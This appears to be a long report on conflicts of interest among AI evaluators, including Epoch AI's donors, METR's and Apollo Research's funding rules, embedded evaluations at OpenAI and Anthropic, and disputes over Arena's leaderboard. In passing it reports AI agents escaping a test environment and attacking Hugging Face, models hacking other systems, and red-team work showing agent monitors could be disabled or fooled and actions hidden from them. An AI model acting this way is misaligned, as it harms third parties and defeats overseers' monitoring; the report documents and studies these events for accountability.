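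The objection is that the shares give Epoch AI a financial interest in an AI boom while it publishes figures on whether one is happening. It estimates chip sales, data-center construction and the pace of AI progress, and investors read those estimates. Holding the shares is a conflict of interest under Bero and Grundy's test, because Epoch AI could sell them and stands to gain from findings in one direction. Epoch AI's older funding page disclosed the shares under the heading "Conflict of Interest", but the current page discloses them in answer to the question "Do you invest in AI?"

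Epoch AI does not disclose on the page which companies it holds shares in, how much it has invested or whether staff can trade before a figure is published, and the seriousness of the conflict depends on these facts. A single chart is unlikely to move the share price of a large chip maker, and any broad index fund would contain some of the same companies. The conflict is small if Epoch AI's holdings are close to an index fund, but a large bet on a few chip makers would be much harder to defend.

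### The donors' Anthropic shares

Epoch AI's main donors also have money in AI. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes a wider pattern of people financing both the industry and research into its dangers, with Moskovitz and Tallinn as examples.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine estimated the shares at $500 million in November 2025, a small amount compared with the roughly $21 billion held by Moskovitz and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The couple have no stake in OpenAI, although Good Ventures gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

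The stake is probably worth far more now. In September 2026, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cited a later Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. At that valuation, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion, but the stake's true value could be much lower.

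Moskovitz says that the shares are all in "our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. If so, he cannot get richer from a figure that makes Anthropic look good, but his foundation can still give away more when Anthropic's shares rise in value. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the details because Good Ventures' latest tax filing groups its private investments into general categories and doesn't name Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself.

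Tallinn led the 2021 round, and his interest is more direct because he invested through his own company, Metaplanet. *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, a November 2026 article in the Czech outlet CzechCrunch, cites Forbes's estimate that he owns 1.15% of Anthropic. At the offer price this was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had put in. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* notes that his exact holding is not public. He cannot sell yet because early shareholders must wait several months after the listing. Tallinn acknowledged the contradiction to the Wall Street Journal, saying that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that backing it also spread the technology.

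Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and his fund together account for 98% of Epoch AI's listed donations. The share that came from Anthropic shareholders may be lower, because Coefficient Giving has other donors and Epoch AI does not say whose money paid for each grant.

Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported these ties and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. According to the article, Anthropic's staff are expected to become large donors to similar nonprofits. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the offer price. Even if Epoch AI finds many new donors, its funding could therefore still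 depend on Anthropic's share price.

The Protos article describes a post in which the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic. The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos did not verify the claim, and its article does not mention Epoch AI. But opponents could make the same argument about Epoch AI, since it also relies on Coefficient Giving.

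### Policy aims and the next renewal

A donor with no shares could still want particular findings. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to Epoch AI, $1.96 million in 2022, under a program on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022). Tuna told Forbes that managing those risks needs coordination across companies and countries, and the couple's grants support policy advocacy and lobbying. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's AI policy grants, wrote under his forum name in *lukeprog's quick takes* that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he stressed that this was a personal view.

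Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, and it describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good. Still, a donor's investments and policy aims could push its figures in the same direction. Evidence of rapid progress helps both investors who want AI companies to be worth more and campaigners who want governments to act. Moskovitz's concern about AI therefore does not necessarily cancel out his stake in it.

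Donors have a clearer influence on what Epoch AI measures. In January 2026 it said that larger donations would let it extend its satellite tracking of data centers to China and other countries. Two months later Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for the public data-center tracker. Whether or not that grant covered the expansion, the amount of funding affects which countries' data centers outsiders can see.

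One small donor, writing on the funding site Manifund, feared that Epoch AI's work might convince more people to join a race to build AI, or show competitors that they were falling behind. The donor decided that the risk was modest and gave a token amount. A main donor that reached the opposite conclusion could stop paying for the data it thought dangerous.

Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than in 2024. The October 2026 grant would cover more than four years at the 2025 rate of spending. But if spending kept growing by 70% a year, the grant would cover 2027 and run out in the spring of 2028. Epoch AI would then need more money from Coefficient Giving, because no other listed donor has given as much as $1 million.

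People disagree about whether a grantee can safely criticize its main donor. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's posts, a critic agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticized it. He thought this was much less true of Good Ventures, and guessed that an organization could lose a grant by publicly criticizing Moskovitz. Muehlhauser posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing the leading AI companies. The examples are some evidence that they can safely criticize Anthropic and OpenAI, but not that they can safely criticize Moskovitz.

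Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI's main donor, was one of two advisers Epoch named when it launched in 2022. By January 2026 he was on Epoch's four-member board.

### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had answered the complaints about FrontierMath three months earlier, announced a start-up called Mechanize with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. It would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to teach AI to do every job in the economy. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch AI and that the other two planned to stay for about another month.

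Many people who worry about AI were furious. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Others said money meant for AI safety had supported people who would now speed up AI. On a forum for effective altruists, one commenter asked whether Epoch AI should return or redirect donations it had raised before its views changed, but conceded that the donors had arguably received the research they paid for.

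Sevilla replied on the forum that he had started Epoch AI to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had since become more skeptical of the risks. He added that his staff held a range of views. In June he wrote that Epoch AI was "not a company incubator", but that it was natural for staff to leave and start things. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety.

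Sevilla answered the complaint about beliefs fairly well. Epoch AI had promised information about AI, and a research group would be less credible if it hired only people who feared AI. But he said less about the conflict of interest. For about a month, two Epoch AI employees were also preparing a business whose natural customers are the AI developers that Epoch AI measures. Sevilla did not say whether Epoch AI had kept them away from any of its work during that time.

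Critics also asked whether Mechanize would have to pay for benchmarks made at Epoch AI. Sevilla said that when staff want to make money from work they did there, Epoch AI might negotiate a deal at a fair price. He did not say whether it had done so with Mechanize. A fair price would protect the donors' money, but the deal would give Epoch AI a commercial tie to a supplier of the AI industry.

The main donor, Coefficient Giving, evidently doesn't require Epoch AI's director to share its fears about AI. Epoch AI dates an $8.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the same month as the announcement. Open Philanthropy may have decided on that grant beforehand, but the much larger grant of October 2026 came long after Sevilla had made his doubts about AI risk public.

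### Donors compared with company clients

These donors are arguably less of a problem than company clients. Coefficient Giving does not build AI models, so Epoch AI never has to score its products. About 93% of Coefficient Giving's money came as general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it likes. A company, by contrast, pays for a particular piece of work and may set conditions, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath.

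Coefficient Giving also has a reason to want accurate figures. Muehlhauser said in Epoch AI's impact report that he and his colleagues often used its estimates to study how soon powerful AI might arrive, a question that shapes their grants. If Epoch AI exaggerated to please them, they would misdirect those grants. An AI company that uses a score in its advertising has less to lose from an error in its favor.

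However, Epoch AI probably depends far more on Coefficient Giving for its survival than on any one client. It could turn down the next commission from xAI without much trouble, but it could not easily replace a donor that gave $22.7 million in a month. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of conflicts of interest, according to a commenter in the discussion with Muehlhauser.

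Company clients are therefore a greater concern than the main donor, Coefficient Giving, for whether Epoch AI scored a particular model fairly. The donor matters more for what Epoch AI tracks, which countries it covers and whether it will still exist in five years. A verification body would need to worry about both. If it asked Epoch AI to stop working for AI companies, Epoch AI would depend even more on Coefficient Giving.

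## METR and Apollo Research: refusing or accepting payment from the companies evaluated

METR takes no money from AI companies, a rule that would make Epoch AI more dependent on its donors if it did the same. Apollo Research charges the companies whose models it tests, and sets conditions on the fee to try to limit the conflict of interest. Both organizations still depend on AI companies for access, and METR has described how its need to stay on good terms with those companies affected a major report.

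### The two policies

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluating a company | Refuses it | Generally asks for a fair market price |
| Pay that depends on the result | Does not arise | Refuses it |
| Other money from AI companies | Refuses it, and also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies | Refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
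| Conflicts among staff | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports | Keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation |

METR was once open to donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now declines any gift made or directed by any employee of these companies. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research and helps keep its work accurate. Freedom to choose research matters as much as accuracy here, because a paying client usually has a say in what an evaluation covers.

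METR accepts some government money. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI.

Apollo Research wants evaluation to grow to resemble larger, older industries, and argues that this requires fair pay. It presents fees as suitable for now and leaves room for other arrangements once the field has matured. There is a good case for charging, since the companies that create the risk then pay for the testing instead of charities. An evaluator with several clients also doesn't depend on one wealthy donor to survive, and fees let it hire more people as demand grows.

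Apollo's ban on pay that depends on the result means it can't earn a bonus for passing a model, which would be the crudest incentive. But the client can still hire a different evaluator next time. Older industries have the same problem, but a company that is legally required to have its accounts audited must hire another auditor if it drops one, while most AI companies can go without an outside evaluation.

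The ban on other grants and investments may be more useful than it looks, because without it a company could pay a modest fee for an evaluation and give a much larger grant for something unrelated, then end the grant after a harsh report. The ban extends to companies that Apollo expects to evaluate, so a company can't get around it by giving the money first. Neither organization's published rule mentions a company's shareholders, though. METR's rule on gifts covers employees, but not all large shareholders are employees, and an outside investor could own a billion dollars' worth of Anthropic.

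In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor (a charity that handles a project's money and legal duties) to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' financial interests. Apollo called the change the best way to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI. By May it had an office in San Francisco and was hiring for many roles.

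Now that Apollo is a company rather than a charitable project, it can sell shares to investors, who will want it to grow. An evaluator grows fastest by winning more work from AI companies, so the change strengthens the incentive that Apollo's rules are meant to counter. It also makes the ban on investments from evaluated companies far more important, because Apollo previously had no shares to sell.

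### METR's finances

METR's income has risen quickly. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The following August, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than all the donations Epoch AI lists since 2022. Protos doubled the figure to an annual rate of $142 million, which is misleading because nothing suggests that METR will raise as much every six months, and donors may pay their commitments over several years.

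METR's first large sum came through The Audacious Project, a funding program housed at TED. METR also thanks foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and several pooled funds. Its donor list is longer and more varied than Epoch AI's but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether most of the money comes from one donor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts subjects, including funding, into six levels of secrecy, from public to restricted even within METR.

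According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, founder and chief executive Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough people despite its fundraising. AI companies want the same researchers and have raised pay sharply.

METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies meter the use of their models, and METR uses the free ones for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably pay for much of its use of publicly available models and end that part of the conflict of interest. It can't do the same for unreleased models, because they aren't for sale.

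### What access cost METR

In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots. It said that it then had no formal arrangements guaranteeing access and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude.

By 2026 METR had access to much more information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it their most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They also supplied unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential facts could be made public, and METR wrote the public report, which was published in May.

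METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, under which METR had to submit some of its reports for approval.

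METR also set out what it had conceded:

- A company could leave the project without any public notice at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymize confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to what companies removed.
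- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR said that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It stood by its conclusions. It also said that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

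The right to leave silently is the most serious of these concessions. Because each company received its private report before approving any disclosure, it could apparently read METR's judgment and then withdraw. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. Even if none did, METR knew while drafting each private report that a harsh one might lead the company to withdraw.

Most careful researchers leave out weak claims, but METR describes doing so only for unflattering ones, and links this caution to its relationships with the companies. If equally weak favorable claims were more likely to stay in, the report would be slightly too favorable to the companies even if every statement in it were true. The lack of comparisons between companies is a larger loss for readers. The report would give little help to a government that wanted to know which company most needed attention, and a verification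 body would constantly need to compare the parties to an agreement.

A commenter on METR's summary of the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The evidence mostly supports this, although companies gain some credibility from METR's involvement.

Donors may also influence how an evaluator presents its work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), sent to supporters in June, called the study the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development, and said that the depth of access had allowed a conclusion "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It does not mention the silent exit or the material that companies removed. METR had published those details a month earlier, but a donor who read only the progress report would have formed a more favorable view of METR's independence.

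### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI progress. He proposed that each frontier company give embedded outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would follow.

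Anthropic had just announced another project with METR. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organizations' systems. Because METR was prominent in both plans, critics attacked its independence, mixing complaints about money, people and beliefs.

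The complaint about money came from a viral post by Kevin Bass, who traced Moskovitz's Anthropic shares through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving to METR. Neither organization appears on METR's published list of donors, though the list is incomplete. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund does appear, so METR has a documented link to an Anthropic shareholder, but through a different donor from the one Bass emphasized.

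How much this link matters depends on the fund's share of METR's income. METR could easily do without the fund if it supplied 1%, but if it supplied a third, the conflict would be serious even though Tallinn has no say in METR's findings.

The complaints about personal ties are better supported. The New York Post, as summarized by The Blaze, pointed out that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who led the center, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. This tie is partly historical, since METR became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR has disclosed more current ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shares a research center, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff.

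Gyges argued that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as conflicted, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Refusing payment doesn't remove such ties. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but readers can't tell from a statement about "some" staff whether those people worked on a particular report. Naming the ties of each report's authors would be intrusive, but METR could say whether any author had a close friend or relative at the company under review.

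The complaints about beliefs concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some members work to prevent global catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. The Post reported that Barnes had close ties to the movement in college and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford, which it linked to the movement. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reported that many in the Trump administration think the movement feeds exaggerated fears about AI. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, though several people close to him are or were.

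Under Bero and Grundy's definition, shared beliefs are an interest but not a conflict of interest. The complaint is also weak because staff who feared AI would be inclined to judge every AI company harshly, including Anthropic. A critic who thinks METR is both too frightened of AI and too soft on Anthropic therefore has to show that it treats Anthropic better than it treats OpenAI or Google. Readers could test this by comparing METR's findings on each company, but METR's decision not to invite comparisons makes that harder.

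Gyges raised two further objections that have little to do with bias. He thought METR had too few staff to check Anthropic, and he pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR, whereas a bank cannot expel the supervisors a regulator sends. METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public cannot make Anthropic give METR access.

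Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or of sections of them. This long familiarity makes METR better at evaluating Anthropic, but by the Institute of Medicine committee's measures it also makes undue influence more likely.

### Early work inside the companies

Embedded evaluation had begun before Amodei's essay. In early 2026, at an Anthropic employee's suggestion, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing a hostile AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

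OpenAI ran a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

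OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. This gave METR less freedom in the summer than it had with the Frontier Risk Report in May.

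AI companies have a legitimate reason for such terms, since they worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. But a company that can remove text to protect a trade secret may also be able to remove text that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

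METR and Redwood also investigated an incident that summer in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI let them examine internal records, and METR published its findings on 26 August. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which METR accepts no compensation.

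METR's findings were damaging, and Painter testified to the US Senate about the incident a month later. This is good evidence that METR will criticize a company whose cooperation it needs. It is weaker evidence of how METR would handle a discovery known only to itself and the company, because the attack was already public and OpenAI would have looked worse by refusing an outside investigation.

### The OpenAI dismissals

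Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, they said they had received different explanations:

- Korbak, who coordinated with METR, said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with it. He had nothing in writing, and said that talking to METR was his job.
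- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.

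OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi reports that The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further, and later accused the three of a "significant breach of trust".

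The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have told it something OpenAI had not cleared. Outsiders can't tell whether he did without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping that evidence private, but doing so leaves its remaining staff to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator.

In an open letter, the three said their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni feared OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

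The dismissals still show one way evaluators depend on companies for access that METR's funding policy can't address. An evaluator inside a company learns much from talking with its employees. Because the company controls their jobs, it can reduce what the evaluator learns without revoking any system access. It can even do this by accident, if employees misread its reasons for dismissing someone.

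### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and to examine whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor training. OpenAI is giving the evaluators access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

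Apollo's terms on publication are clearer than those METR and Redwood accepted in the summer:

- Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess.
- OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

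The condition on employees' statements protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But it also restricts evidence that an evaluator can get only by being on site, and it lets OpenAI learn what its employees tell Apollo. After the October dismissals, some employees may prefer not to talk to Apollo.

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators have less access than employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments in September's White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Zvi is right about the difference, because OpenAI gives evaluators the access it decides each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can come across a problem nobody thought to look for.

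METR's policy is to take no compensation for risk assessments, so its donors are in effect paying for the staff it sends to OpenAI. Apollo generally charges for its work, so OpenAI is probably paying for Apollo's six-person team. If so, OpenAI has both a paid and an unpaid evaluator working inside it under the same program. Comparing their reports could give a rough idea of whether the fee affects what evaluators report, though a fair comparison would require both to examine the same question.

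On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, on legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that his principles include embedded evaluators and mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations they license. The government could also block a model's release or training if the risk was unacceptable. Under such a law, a company could not easily turn away evaluators it disliked, so METR would no longer have to protect its relationships as it described in May. But Apollo would still need to keep its clients if AI companies could choose which licensed evaluator to hire.

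## Arena, Scale AI and Hugging Face: rankings and data hosts paid or owned by AI companies

Arena publicly ranks AI models and earns its money from the companies that make them. It began as a university project with no revenue, and the best evidence that it favored large companies comes from that period. The issue with Scale AI, which makes benchmarks, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and data, is ownership. Meta holds nearly half of Scale AI, and Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face.

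### Arena's path from Berkeley to a $1.7 billion valuation

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 as doctoral students at Berkeley, working with Ion Stoica, a professor who had co-founded several software companies. Zhang writes in *LMArena* that volunteers, academic funds and sponsors supported the project. The sponsors included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, which later bought shares.

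Visitors to Arena ask their own questions, vote on answers from two models, and only then learn which models they were. A statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests. The ratings measure which answers visitors prefer, and these are not always the most accurate.

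The founders formed a company, LMArena, in April 2025 and shortened its name to Arena the following January. It raised $100 million in May 2025. Asplund, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, puts its valuation in that round at $600 million. In January 2026 LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million and a valuation of $1.7 billion. The University of California's investment arm co-led that round, so the university where Arena began now has a financial interest in the company's growth.

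Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025. The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers, and Arena ranks models from all four. Arena gives customers detailed results based on visitors' feedback, along with samples of that feedback, and commits to a delivery date. The research firm Sacra reports that customers can also test models before release, and that AI companies pay according to how many contests, votes and questions they use.

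LMArena said that its annualized sales had passed $30 million in December 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had reached $100 million by June 2026, and Sacra estimates the same figure. Annualized sales project recent sales over a full year, but Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income depends on use and is not recurring. A customer unhappy with its ranking could therefore buy less the next month.

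When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest." It had argued in an earlier post that neutrality was essential to its success as a business. The argument has some merit, because AI companies would pay less for feedback from a ranking that nobody believed. But the fear of losing trust best deters bias that outsiders can see, and Arena's critics needed months of data collection to find the problems they complained about.

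SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that the top three models on Arena in January 2026 came from Google and xAI. Both companies are customers, but companies with the strongest models also tend to have the most money to spend on evaluations, so this is not evidence of favoritism. A fair test for favoritism would compare how paying and non-paying companies do on Arena and on other rankings. This would require a full list of customers and payments, which Arena's announcements do not include.

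### How private testing raises a score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) audited Arena, covering 2 million contests and 243 models. Its main complaint was that Arena let companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they liked best.

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private model versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The researchers identified each version's maker by asking the model itself, so a few attributions may be wrong. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for the NeurIPS conference later that year describes a company that tested 27 versions and then published a model that ranked second, but does not name Meta.

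Publishing only the best result raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits five identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Each copy receives a limited number of votes, so the measured ratings differ by chance:

| Copy | Measured rating |
|---|---|
| A | 1187 |
| B | 1196 |
| C | 1200 |
| D | 1204 |
| E | 1213 |
| Average | 1200 |

The company publishes E and withdraws the others. Its model ranks above a better competitor that was tested once and received its true rating of 1205. If each rating has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest rating among five identical copies will be about 12 points too high on average. The excess rises to about 15 points with ten copies and 20 points with 27.

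Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere to Arena without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

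The two sides' estimates of the effect differed widely. Singh and colleagues reported in one passage that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 10 versions raised it by about 100. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the critics' original simulation drew ratings from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve.

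Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests is about what identical models would produce if their ratings had a margin of error of 10 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests requires versions that differ in how much voters like them. LMArena argued that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable from the company's point of view, but for a reader comparing two companies, the difference in ratings may partly reflect which one ran more tests.

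LMArena also noted that the effect of chance fades as new votes come in. If copy E receives as many votes after its release as before, the expected excess falls by half. However, companies advertise their rankings when they release a model, which is when the excess is largest.

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 in LMArena's ranking from the one it released for download. People therefore judged the public model by another version's result, as they had with OpenAI's first FrontierMath score for o3. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena then added the released version to the site and said it was updating its rules.

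### Unequal access to visitors' questions

Companies with models on Arena can also collect the questions that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Companies that ran their models on their own servers could collect every question, while the others often had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

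Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues tested how much the data could help by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and comparing each with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult questions from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Contests won against Meta's model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
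|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the share of wins but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena objected that the 500 questions are a separate, fixed test graded by an AI model, so the experiment does not show that the gain would be the same in human votes. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. But results on that test closely follow Arena's ranking, so some of the advantage would probably carry over to human votes.

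LMArena also accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, which by LMArena's count took part in 40.9% of contests. Singh and colleagues gave separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models, and these add up to 38.6%, so the two counts differ by only 2.3 percentage points.

LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle. But these rules still favor companies that know how to use them, and Singh and colleagues said they had not known that some companies were privately testing several versions until they contacted Arena about something else in November 2024.

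### The critics' own conflict of interest

"The Leaderboard Illusion" has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere or its research laboratory. Cohere sells models that Arena ranks, so it stood to gain from a change in the rules. The project began after the authors noticed that one of their own models appeared in few contests. LMArena said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

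The paper disclosed the submissions, and its other co-authors came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT and from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. More importantly, much of its case does not depend on trusting the authors. LMArena disputed the size of the effects and whether its policy was secret, but did not deny that Meta had tested 27 versions. The audit shows that a source with a conflict of interest can produce evidence that the other side largely has to accept.

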